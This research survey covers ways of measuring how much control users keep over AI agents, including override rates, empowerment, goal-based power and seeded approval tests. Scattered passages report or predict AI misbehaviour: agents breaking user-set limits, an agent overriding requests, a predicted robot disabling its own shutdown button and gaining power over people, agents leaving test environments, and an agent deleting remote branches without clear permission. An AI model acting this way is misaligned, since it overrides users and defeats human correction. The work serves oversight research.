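For GPT-5.5 after a long conversation, the difference is 12.4 − 1.0 = 11.4 percentage points. Small rates can matter if the situation recurs. If the agent had an independent 12.4% chance of breaking a limit in each of ten resumed tasks, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.876¹⁰ = 73%. Repeating the limit helps, but the user has to remember to do it before the agent acts.

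### Choosing the goals

Researchers can tell whether an agent overrides its user only by testing goals that go against the agent's own tendencies. They can find these tendencies by first giving the agent a neutral request, such as "book me a trip", many times.

Chang and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.404 when users asked it to change difficulty and formality in the same direction, such as harder to read and more formal. When users asked for opposite changes, such as harder to read and less formal, the error rose to 0.535. Chang and colleagues sample goals evenly across the whole space because, they warn, benchmarks built from real conversations may contain few of the rarer combinations.

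Taking goals from the system's own outputs can also hide overriding. Version 2 of the travel agent only ever books A or B, so a researcher who samples its bookings will only ever test those two. The table gives the share of users who get the trip they want for different sets of goals, with each goal in a set equally common:

| Goals in the test | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70% | 100% |
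| C and D | 70% | 0% |
| A, B, C and D | 70% | 50% |

With only A and B, version 2 gets a perfect score and seems to give users more control than version 1.

The same problem affects how researchers divide the shortfall between the two gaps. Suppose a user values the trip they want at 1 and any other at 0. Version 2 then falls short by an average of 0.5 across the four goals. If "producible" means any trip version 2 would ever book, the whole 0.5 is a producibility gap. If it means any trip the agent could book with its tools, the whole 0.5 is a steerability gap. The second definition is better for measuring control, because an agent could score better under the first by refusing more requests. To check that a goal is achievable, researchers can have a person carry it out with the same tools and permissions as the agent.

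Researchers also need to decide how much weight to give each goal. If 45% of real users want A, 45% want B, and 5% each want C and D, version 2 satisfies 90% of them and version 1 only 70%. Version 2 serves the average user better, even though one user in ten can't get the trip they want. Weighting goals by how common they are measures how well an agent serves its users as a group, but researchers need the result for each goal to find out whether the agent overrides some users.

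## Calculating the person's share of the outcome

A goal-reaching test can show that a user got what they wanted, but not how much of the result came from the user rather than the agent. Some researchers try to calculate the user's share of an outcome as a percentage. Their measures use entropy and mutual information, so they divide up the variation in outcomes over many cases.

### What the machine leaves unexplained

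Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's causal responsibility as the fraction of the outcome's entropy that remains for someone who knows everything the machine measured, concluded and recommended:

responsibility = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken, and Y stands for all the machine's variables.

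Suppose an alarm on a production line sounds in half the cases. The operator stops the line 90% of the time when it sounds and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The line therefore stops in half the cases, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows whether the alarm sounded still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about whether the line stopped, the same as for the coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The operator's share is therefore 47%, even though the operator goes against the alarm only one time in ten.

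An operator who always follows the alarm has a share of 0%, and one who ignores it completely has a share of 100%. The formula doesn't measure whether the operator's decisions are good. If the alarm is wrong one time in ten, an operator who overrules it only when it is wrong has a share of 47%, the same as one who overrules it equally often at random.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that identifies targets but lets an operator decide whether to attack. In their numerical example, an ideal operator's share falls below 20% once the weapon is more than twice as good as the operator at distinguishing targets from other objects. The operator still makes every final decision but mostly accepts the weapon's recommendations. The model ignores time, so it gives the same share to an operator who must authorize each attack as to one who can only veto it, although a veto may come too late.

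In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019), the setting is an Israeli dairy where a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty and an operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors wrongly reports that a tank is empty. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty 90% of the time. But alerts are so reliable that even when the operator believes the tank still has milk in it, the chance that it is empty is 99.775%. The expected costs, in shekels, are then:

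- climbing up to check: 0.99775 × 750 ≈ 748
- flushing the tank: 0.00225 × 5,040 ≈ 11

The operator should therefore always flush the tank, so the operator's share is 0%. But when the researchers described a case in which flushing ruined 2,000 litres of milk, the shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and three other employees gave similar answers. Only the control-room operator they asked thought the operator's responsibility was low.

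Five answers are too few to generalize from, but the managers may have had a point. In the case they read about, the supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a tank usually lasts about four hours. The operator could also have easily called the supervisor. The calculation doesn't account for these details because it uses the same 90% figure for every alert. Nor does a share of 0% mean that the operator was powerless, since they could have checked the tank.

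The model is more useful for detecting people who approve whatever a machine recommends. Suppose an agent recommends 80% of its proposed purchases and marks the rest as doubtful, and its user approves exactly the ones it recommends. The log records a human decision on every purchase, but the user's share is 0%. But if the agent recommends everything and the user approves everything, the outcome has no entropy and the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0, so the user's share is undefined.

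### Predicted, measured and felt shares

The predictions assume that people make the best possible use of the machine's advice. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether real people come close. In the first experiment, 60 students played a quality inspector who had to reject defective items. Defective items tended to be longer than good ones, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified each item.

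For half the students, the overlap was so large that they could judge only about 69% of items correctly on their own, while the other half could reach about 87%. Every student used two systems, one 69% accurate and the other 87% accurate, for 100 items each, of which the first 50 were practice. They then answered three questions about how much they had relied on the system, and the researchers converted the answers into a rating of the student's own contribution.

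| Student's accuracy alone | System's accuracy | Predicted share | Measured share | Own rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The second experiment gave 30 less accurate students two systems that were equally good at telling items apart but balanced the two kinds of error differently. One balanced them as the students' scoring did. The other was overcautious, catching 99.6% of defective items but also flagging 65% of good ones. The model predicted that students would rely much less on the overcautious system, giving them a 73% share of the outcome, compared with 12% for the other system. The measured shares were 85% and 43%. Because the students acted last, they were able to take back more of the decision when a capable system balanced errors differently than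 they did.

Across the six conditions in the two experiments, predicted shares correlated with measured shares at 0.98, and measured shares with students' own ratings at 0.94. These correlations show that the model gets the order of the conditions right, but not that it predicts the size of the share. The model predicted that less accurate students with the better system would contribute 12%, but they contributed 46%. Their ratings seem to have depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed.

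A larger share isn't always better. The same students relied too much on their own judgment, which raised their share of the outcome above the model's recommended level. They told good items from bad less well than the system did alone, and would have got more of what they wanted by following the light every time.

### One past decision

After an accident, investigators want to know about a single decision, but entropy can't be calculated from one case. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers two measures for single decisions, one concerning the information behind the decision and the other concerning the choice itself.

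In their example, a warning system reports a problem, but the person's own observation strongly suggests there is none. Based on the system alone, the probability of a problem is 72%. Based on the person's observation alone, it is 1%, and on both together it is 8%. The first measure compares how far the combined estimate is from each of the other two:

share of information = distance from the system's estimate ÷ sum of both distances

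Distance here means the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical probability distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The combined estimate is 0.585 from the system's estimate and 0.153 from the person's, so the person's share is 0.585 ÷ (0.585 + 0.153) = 79%. This is the share for someone who weighs the evidence perfectly, not a measure of what the person was actually thinking.

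The second measure is how reasonable the choice was, given what the person knew:

reasonableness = e^(expected value of the choice) ÷ e^(expected value of the best choice)

Ignoring the warning had an expected value of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for acting on it. The person ignored it, which was the best choice and scores 1, even though there turned out to be a problem. The measure therefore helps avoid judging people by results they couldn't have foreseen.

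The scores between 0 and 1 are less trustworthy because they depend on the units used to measure value. If the investigator counts in dollars, a choice worth one dollar less than the best one scores e^(−1) ≈ 0.37. If the investigator counts in cents, the same choice scores e^(−100), which is practically zero.

### The person's share of a text

ResQu credits the person with whatever the machine doesn't explain. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, do the opposite and credit the person with whatever their input does explain. Their ratio for a text y written from a prompt x is

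human contribution = [I(y) − I(y|x)] ÷ I(y)

I(y) is the text's self-information, a measure of how surprising it is to a language model. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Give the model the finished text without the prompt, and record the probability it assigns to each token given the ones before it.
2. Do the same with the prompt included.
3. Add up −log₂ of the probabilities from each pass to get I(y) and I(y|x).

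If a text has 100 bits of self-information without the prompt and 40 bits with it, the human contribution is 60%.

Xie and colleagues started from 2,000 each of news articles, poems, paper abstracts and patent abstracts. They had models polish the whole text or write a new one from only a summary, a title or (except for poems) a subject. Scores fell in that order, as expected if people who supply less contribute less. The order held even when a different model did the scoring, which matters because users can't see the probabilities of many commercial models. With the same prompt, scores also fell when the output was longer or more random.

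Human judges agreed with the ratio on 95.93% of 1,500 pairs of texts, but the researchers included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which weakens this support for the ratio. They also told the judges to define human contribution as the proportion of the information that came from the human input, so the judges' agreement doesn't show that this definition is right.

*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) describes an easy way to inflate the score. The researchers added eight random codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11", to a request that contained only a title, and asked the model to include them in the article. The codes are almost impossible to predict without the prompt and almost certain with it, so they add a lot to the score. In a test with one Llama model, these articles scored higher than articles written from a summary of the key ideas. With another model,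 the same articles averaged 85% when scored against the full prompt and 15% when the codes were removed from the prompt used for scoring.

They also point out that a transcript doesn't show who wrote the prompt, a problem that better scoring can't fix. Suppose a person deserves 80% of the credit if they wrote the prompt and none if they pasted it from another model. Any single estimate would be wrong by at least 40 percentage points in one of the two cases. With agents, the recorded context often includes retrieved documents and a company's standing instructions. If a score treats all of this as the user's input, a passenger using an airline's agent would get credit for rules the airline wrote.

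Another objection is that the ratio compares the prompt with no prompt at all, so even a generic request earns credit. *Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) instead uses what a model would write from the task description alone as the baseline. The method extracts facts from a document and removes them one at a time, each time having a model rewrite the document from the remaining facts, until the result is no more surprising than the baseline. For news articles, with the headline as the task description, the median share of facts removed was 70% for human articles and 0% for generated ones. This is a better test of originality, but it doesn't measure control, because a user who wants an ordinary article and gets exactly that would score close to zero.

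### The travel agent's share

ResQu doesn't transfer directly to the travel agent, because the agent acts last. Anyone who knows which trip the agent decided on also knows the booking, so the formula gives the user 0% with both versions. A fairer test is the share of the bookings' entropy that the user's requests account for:

user's share = I(request; booking) ÷ H(booking)

Douer and Meyer describe this ratio, known as Theil's uncertainty coefficient, as related to their own measure. The human-contribution ratio over many sessions equals the same coefficient if the information is totalled across sessions before dividing.

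| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the bookings | 2 bits | 0.811 bits |
| Entropy left after learning the request | 1.357 bits | 0 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.643 bits | 0.811 bits |
| **User's share** | **32%** | **100%** |
| **Requests met** | **70%** | **50%** |

The user's share triples from version 1 to version 2, although version 2 overrides half of all requests. Version 1's slips are random, so they add variation that doesn't come from the user. Version 2 overrides requests by a fixed rule, so the request fully determines the booking, and all the variation in bookings comes from the user.

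The result is equally odd for a single session. If a user asks version 2 for trip C and gets A, the human contribution is 100%, because that request always leads to A. If a user asks version 1 for trip A and gets it, the contribution is only (2 − 0.515) ÷ 2 = 74%.

Dividing by the entropy of the bookings also hides how few outcomes are left. If users asked for B in only one of a hundred sessions and version 2 booked A in all the others, the users' share would still be 100%. Channel capacity, a different quantity, measures how many outcomes users could reliably bring about.

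The share can fall when an agent becomes more obedient. If developers change version 2 so that it overrides requests for C and D only half the time, at random, users get the trip they ask for in 75% of sessions instead of 50%. The mutual information rises to 1.25 bits, but the entropy of the bookings rises more, to 1.75 bits, so the user's share drops from 100% to 71%.

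## Counting the outcomes a person could bring about

A user can account for all the variation in an agent's outcomes and still have only two outcomes to choose from. Empowerment measures how many outcomes a person could reliably bring about, whether or not they try. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how much influence an animal or a robot has on its surroundings. Researchers have since applied it to people who work with AI assistants and to the assistants themselves, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing whose empowerment it measures.

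### Channel capacity

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give the definition:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is the action or sequence of actions a person takes, S′ is the resulting state, and p(a) is how often they choose each action. In communication theory, this maximum is a channel's capacity, the most information it can carry per use. Here the channel runs from the person's actions to the state of the world.

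Raising 2 to the power of the empowerment gives an effective number of outcomes. If every action leads to the same result, empowerment is 0 bits and the number is 1. If four actions lead to four different results, empowerment is 2 bits and the number is 4. If the results of those four actions partly overlap, the number is between 1 and 4.

Jung and colleagues calculated empowerment over three moves for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. It ranged from about 5 to about 16 effective outcomes. It was high in the middle of the grid, where the taxi could go in any direction, and low in the corners. Nobody had given the program the information that taxis carry passengers, but empowerment also rose near a waiting passenger, because picking the passenger up gave the taxi one more way to change things.

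Empowerment takes the maximum over p(a) because mutual information depends on the user's habits. If a user asks version 2 of the travel agent for trip B once in a hundred sessions, the mutual information between requests and bookings is 0.08 bits. If they ask for B half the time, it is 1 bit, even though the agent is the same. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes empowerment as a property of the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, not of how anyone chooses among those actions. For a user, the agent's behaviour is part of the dynamics, so the user's empowerment can change when the agent is replaced but not when only the user's habits change.

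A researcher can calculate a user's empowerment from the same runs used to measure an instruction's counterfactual influence, provided the runs cover every request the user could make in the time allowed. The only extra step is to find the mix of requests that gives the highest mutual information, which the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm does by adjusting the mix repeatedly until the mutual information stops rising. Chance inflates this result too. With only ten runs of each request, an agent that ignored its user and booked one of the four trips at random would seem to give the user around 0.2 bits of empowerment.

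Version 1 treats the four trips alike, so the best mix uses each request equally often. Empowerment is then 0.643 bits, the same as the mutual information behind the user's share, or about 1.6 effective outcomes. For version 2, requests for B make up half of the best mix, which gives exactly 1 bit, or two outcomes. Version 2 scores higher, even though it overrides half of all requests, because empowerment is greater when the user can be certain of the result. No request to version 1 guarantees a particular trip, whereas a user of version 2 can be certain of getting A or B.

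### A second try

That ranking assumes the user gets one request. Suppose they can cancel for free and ask again. With version 1, they can check each booking and repeat the request if it is wrong. They get the right trip within two requests 91% of the time, within three 97.3% of the time, and within five 99.8% of the time. Their empowerment over the final booking is then at least 1.42, 1.78 and 1.97 bits, and it approaches 2 bits as the number of tries grows. With version 2 it stays at 1 bit, because no number of requests will produce C or D.

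The improvement depends on the user checking each booking. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) distinguishes open-loop empowerment, where someone fixes a sequence of actions at the start, from closed-loop empowerment, where each action can depend on what has happened so far. A user of version 1 who sends five requests without looking at the bookings still has only 0.643 bits of empowerment, since each request replaces the previous booking. Closed-loop figures therefore overstate the control of users who, like this one, don't watch their agents. For users who do, open-loop figures are too low.

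A user can try again without loss only if the first attempt can be undone without loss. A non-refundable ticket purchase can't be, so the one-request ranking is the relevant one in that case.

### Empowerment under actual behaviour

The travel example has only four possible requests, but real users can type anything, so no experiment covers every request. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) drops the maximum and uses "effective empowerment", the mutual information between what a person actually does and the states that follow. Effective empowerment can never exceed empowerment. If users ask for the four trips equally often, effective empowerment is 0.643 bits with version 1 and 0.811 bits with version 2.

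Effective empowerment is easier to estimate, but it again depends on users' habits. Suppose people learn that version 2 never books C or D, stop asking for them, and ask for A and B equally often. Their effective empowerment rises from 0.811 bits to 1 bit, even though the only change is that they have given up on half of what they wanted.

People can also be wrong about the channel. *Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, calculated from how the world responds to a person's actions, from subjective empowerment, calculated from how the person believes it responds. A user who hasn't noticed version 2's substitutions has 2 bits of subjective empowerment but only 1 bit of objective empowerment.

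Myers and colleagues estimate the person's effective empowerment by contrastive learning, which trains neural networks to tell real pairs from mismatched ones:

1. Record many moments of joint work: the state, the person's action, the assistant's action, and the state some time later.
2. Train a network to pick the later state that really followed out of a batch of others, given the earlier state and both actions.
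3. Train another to do the same without the person's action.
4. Subtract the second network's score from the first's, and average the difference.

The difference in scores approximates the logarithm of how many times more likely the person's action made the later state. With version 1 and equally common requests, booking A after a request for A gives log₂(0.7 ÷ 0.25) = 1.485, and booking C after the same request gives log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.25) = −1.322. The average is 0.7 × 1.485 − 0.3 × 1.322 = 0.643 bits, which is the mutual information.

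The estimate can be off by an unknown constant. This doesn't matter for training an assistant to maximize the estimate, which is what Myers and colleagues wanted to do. But it could distort a comparison of two versions of an agent, because the constant may differ between them.

In the experiments, an assistant learned to raise a simulated person's effective empowerment without knowing the person's goal. On a grid where it could move blocks out of the person's way, it did about as well on the easiest task as an assistant using an earlier approximation, which measures how widely the results of random actions spread. On harder versions with more blocks, it did much better, while the earlier method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, pairs with the new assistant scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 for a random assistant and 39.2 for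 one that tried to infer the person's reward. The gain was smaller in a ring-shaped kitchen, where the scores were 8.4 with the new assistant and 6.0 with a random one. The simulated people in Overcooked were programs trained to imitate human players, so the results don't show how real people would have fared.

Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the average reward the person gets. The proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states and that every state is reachable. Real users want some outcomes far more than others, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to them.

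### Assistants trained to empower a programmer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. When a programmer types something predictable, the keystrokes carry little information about what the program will become. An assistant should write that part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. To build training examples, the method cuts existing code at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the text that follows. It keeps the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold and trains the assistant to suggest only that much. The surprisal of the next piece of text (its negative log probability under the model) serves as a rough upper bound on the programmer's effective empowerment at that point.

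With a simulated programmer, the trained assistants raised the success rate on hard coding problems by an average of 192% over assistants trained on the same code without the stopping rule. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people use two assistants for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which, and 78% said they would rather use the empowerment-trained one. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it.

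It is hard to tell whether these people had more control. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the other made about 333, averaging 82. People using the trained assistant therefore saw about a third as much text, and they may have preferred it only because there was less to read. Preference and acceptance don't show whether people could have written a wider range of programs, and every task had one fixed goal. The studies also used different thresholds. The assistant stopped once the probability of its suggestion fell below about 80% with the simulated programmer, but continued down to about 6% with people.

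The method also assumes that the programmer doesn't need to decide on predictable text. This is often true, but a default setting that makes a database public is predictable if most programmers leave it in place, and the user may want to change it.

### The agent's own empowerment

An agent also has empowerment, which is higher the more states it can reliably reach through its clicks, tool calls and messages. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) presents EELMA, a method that estimates an agent's effective empowerment from the text of its sessions. They propose it as a measure of general capability that needs no hand-written goals.

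EELMA subtracts scores in the same way as Myers and colleagues, but uses the agent's action in place of the person's. Text can describe one state in many ways, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", so a program that counts each sentence as a separate state gets the probabilities wrong. EELMA therefore first converts the text into numerical representations in which sentences with similar meanings are close together.

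Song and colleagues checked EELMA on grid puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi, where they could calculate the true values. Its estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. When they reworded the descriptions at random, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits on the grids and 0.44 bits on the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for EELMA.

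On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, empowerment correlated with task reward at 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the four domains. In the fourth, online shopping, the relationship was flat, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. The correlation pooled across domains was only 0.39. Even the high correlations are modest evidence because the comparison included only four models.

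The exceptions show that varied outcomes can raise the empowerment score even when a model does its tasks badly. One model did badly on the simulated Reddit but had a high score because it went to real websites outside the test in 40% of its sessions. In a customer-service test where every model failed at least 93% of the tasks, the smallest models had the highest empowerment. They made up invalid tool calls and received a variety of error messages, which EELMA counted as influence.

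EELMA can also pick out moments when an agent becomes able to bring about more outcomes. On a site where the agent had to find a password and log in, entering valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average and invalid attempts scored −0.094. Nobody had to list logging in beforehand as an action to watch for. Song and colleagues attribute the negative value to the approximation.

If a user can affect the outcome only through the agent, their requests can't carry more information about the outcome than the agent's actions do. The agent's empowerment is therefore an upper bound on the user's. When the agent's empowerment rises, the user's can rise, fall or stay the same.

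Suppose version 1's slips come from an unreliable booking site. Then the agent and its user each have 0.643 bits of empowerment for a single booking. Version 2 uses a reliable site and could book any of the four trips, so it has 2 bits, but it gives its user only 1. If an agent on the same site honoured every request, it and its user would both have 2 bits. Measuring the agent's and the user's empowerment on the same tasks therefore shows how much choice the agent keeps for itself, which is one bit for version 2 and none for the obedient agent.

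This comparison has to use the maximum. Version 2 actually books A three times in four, so its effective empowerment is 0.811 bits, the same as its user's. The agent never uses its ability to book C and D, so neither figure reflects that the user can't get them.

### Counting goals

Like total variation distance, empowerment doesn't depend on anybody getting what they want, and the next-trip agent gives its user the full 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham count attainable goals instead. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a first version, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a similar formula from explicit requirements:

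power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum runs over every goal g the person might have. C(g) is the probability that they would reach g if they pursued it, reduced for delay. The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how strongly the measure favours reliable outcomes.

Several of the requirements are hard to dispute. The names of the goals shouldn't matter, better odds for any goal should raise the result, and adding a goal the person has no chance of reaching shouldn't change it. If someone makes two unrelated choices, such as a trip and a newspaper subscription, the power they have over each should add up. The requirement with the largest effect is a preference for reliability, meaning that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes should have more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses with four different possible outcomes in total. This requires ζ to be above 1, and Heitzig and Potham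 suggest 2. With that value, the sum is 2 × 1² = 2 for the certain outcomes and 4 × 0.5² = 1 for the coin tosses.

For the travel agent, the chances of reaching the four goals are 0.7 each with version 1 and 1, 1, 0 and 0 with version 2:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of chances (ζ = 1) | 2.8 | 2 |
| Power with ζ = 1 | 1.49 bits | 1 bit |
| Sum of squared chances (ζ = 2) | 1.96 | 2 |
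| Power with ζ = 2 | 0.97 bits | 1 bit |
| Power with ζ = 2 and up to two requests | 1.73 bits | 1 bit |

Adding up the chances puts version 1 well ahead, but squaring them first (ζ = 2) puts version 2 narrowly ahead. The order changes at a ζ of about 1.94, so for a single request the ranking depends on a value judgement about how many uncertain options are worth one certain one. If the person can make a second request, version 1 is ahead even at ζ = 2.

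Because greater reliability raises the score, the score could fall when an agent becomes more erratic, even if the user's requests have as much effect as before. With ζ at 2, an agent that always books A scores 0 bits and one that books at random scores −2 bits, although the user has no influence over either.

### A model of the person

To calculate C(g), a researcher must make an assumption about how people would pursue each goal. With the agent that books the next trip on the list after the one requested, all four chances are 0 if users ask for the trip they want. If users have worked out the agent's rule, all four chances are 1, and their power is 2 bits.

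Heitzig and Potham regard this dependence as an advantage, because it lets the measure allow for human mistakes. Their clearest example is the size of a menu. Every extra option adds a goal, but people who sometimes choose wrongly become a little less likely to pick the option they want. If their behaviour follows a common model in which β measures how consistently they choose well, the best number of options is about

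(e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1)

With ζ = 2, the best menu has about 6 options for β = 2 and about 19 for β = 3, whereas ordinary empowerment would always favour a longer menu. The same reasoning supports asking for confirmation. In the 2026 model, people who make a mistake one time in ten and lose little by waiting do best when the agent asks them to confirm an order once before carrying it out.

A small change in the assumed β triples the size of the recommended menu, and nobody has estimated β for people directing language-model agents. Heitzig and Potham also warn of "wishful thinking", in which an AI system that maximises the measure works from a convenient but inaccurate model of people. They call for independent attempts to break the approach.

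They designed the measure as a goal for AI systems, and some of their predictions about such systems matter for using it to measure control. In a small 2025 simulation, a robot trained on this goal fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved aside to let a person pass, without knowing where the person wanted to go. It did this in all five training runs. Yet the 2026 analysis predicts that under most conditions such a robot would disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently end its help. A person's total score can therefore rise even as they lose the power to get rid of the robot. The robot could also gain more power than the people it serves, for instance from research findings that only it understands.

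### What aims reveal about outcomes

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two approaches through goal revelation, their term for the mutual information between a person's aim and the outcome that follows. Empowerment sets an upper limit on goal revelation and goal-based power sets a lower one, but the limits can be far apart. In simulations of random one-step environments, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

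High goal revelation doesn't mean that people succeed. For example, an observer can work out from the next-trip agent's bookings exactly which trip each user wanted. Only the lower limit offers any assurance that people succeed, because it is based on how often they reach their goals.

Researchers can estimate a version of that limit from session logs, using two rates. One, p, is how often users get what they aimed for. The other, q, is how often they would get it by chance, if aims and outcomes were shuffled between users:

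lower limit = p log₂(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

With four equally common aims, q is 0.25 for both versions of the travel agent. Version 1 has a p of 0.7, which gives 0.643 bits, and version 2 has a p of 0.5, which gives 0.208 bits. This is one of the few information measures that rank version 1 higher after a single request. It requires a record of what each user was aiming for, including aims users have given up on, but not a list of everything the user could have asked for. The result must be reported with the success rate, because the formula also gives a positive number when users succeed less often than chance.

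### Options nobody wants

Suppose version 2's developers let users choose among 1,024 background colours for the booking confirmation. If the outcome variable includes the colour, users gain 10 bits of empowerment, for a total of 11, but they still can't reach C or D. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant that maximises empowerment can select an interface with endless irrelevant choices over one that lets people reach every goal they might have.

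Researchers can leave the colour out of the outcome variable or use a goal-based measure with only the trips as goals. Either way, they must decide what users might care about, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. But a list of goals drawn from current users may be too narrow. A user who has never wanted trip D may want it when a relative moves there, and an agent that has dropped D by then has taken away an option the user now wants. Counting unused options is therefore useful, provided someone could plausibly come to want them.

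People also give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues don't want an assistant to discourage a couple from having a child because they could then travel to fewer places. Song and colleagues observe that one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones. These are good reasons not to make an agent maximise its user's options. They are weaker objections to using empowerment as a measurement, because a researcher can record the options open to someone before a decision and separate the ones they knowingly gave up from the ones they lost.

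### What counts as a state

Which of two agents ranks higher can depend on how the outcome is described. Suppose a user makes five requests and the recorded state lists all five bookings, including the cancelled ones. With version 2, the user can produce any of 32 sequences of A and B, which is 5 bits. With version 1, the user has 5 × 0.643 = 3.2 bits. If the state includes only the final booking, and the user checks each booking, version 1 gives almost 2 bits and version 2 gives 1.

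The count also depends on how precisely outcomes are recorded. A user who can set a thermostat anywhere from 15 to 25 degrees has 11 settings (3.5 bits) if the record is to the nearest degree, and 101 settings (6.7 bits) if it is to the nearest tenth. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that the number of bits can grow without limit for continuous quantities without noise, and suggests fixing a resolution in advance.

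To compare versions fairly, a researcher can choose the outcome variable, its precision and the number of requests before seeing any results, and use the same choices for every version. Repeating the calculation for one, two and five requests also shows whether the ranking changes with the number of requests. It does for the travel agent, so it would be misleading to say that one version gives users more empowerment without stating the number of requests.

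### Bystanders

An agent could give its user more options by reserving a seat on all four trips until the user decides. Other travellers would then find the trips full. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this bystander disempowerment and define it as a difference:

bystander disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the actual assistant

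They measured it in small simulated grids containing a user, a bystander, and an assistant trained to help only the user. The reference assistant acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability and trained the assistant in two ways. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
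|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Giving the assistant more abilities didn't always increase the harm to the bystander. The assistant that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever they might get in the way. The one that raised the user's empowerment seldom had a reason to freeze them, perhaps because its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random. In other layouts the harm came from neglect. For example, when a bystander started out trapped in a corner, the assistant never moved the box because freeing them did nothing for the user.

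These percentages come from tiny grids with scripted people who never adapt, so they are weak evidence of how often real assistants harm third parties. They do show that an agent can increase its user's control by reducing someone else's, and that the user's figure does not reflect that loss. A study of an agent that works with shared calendars, budgets or code therefore needs a separate figure for the other people affected.

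Combining different people's figures is harder. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The sum weighted the two people equally, which may be wrong when one of them is paying for the assistant or when the other never agreed to its presence. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each one can do.

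## Testing approvals, interruptions and stop commands

Measuring empowerment over several requests requires assuming that people check what the agent does and step in when something is wrong. Experiments can test whether people do this and whether the agent then changes its behavior.

### Planting a bad request

Approving an action gives a user control only if they would have refused a different one. Session logs rarely show whether they would have, because most requests deserve approval. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, the approval rates of a user who refuses only the dangerous ones and a user who approves every prompt will differ by just 0.1 percentage points.

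A seeded test gets around this:

1. Write requests that the user should clearly refuse, preferably based on real incidents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of some code. The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local ones.
2. Insert one bad request at a random point in an ordinary session, and make sure the action can't run whatever the user answers.
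3. Record whether the user refuses it.
4. Record how often the same users refuse legitimate requests.

The last step is necessary because a user who refuses everything will catch every bad request. Subtracting one rate from the other deals with this:

discrimination = share of bad requests refused − share of good requests refused

People who refuse everything score 0, and so do people who approve everything.

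*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends seeded tests as a regular check on human oversight. It also suggests using real past cases, for which reviewers first establish the right answers with plenty of time. Comparing those answers with what people catch at their normal workload shows which known problems they miss.

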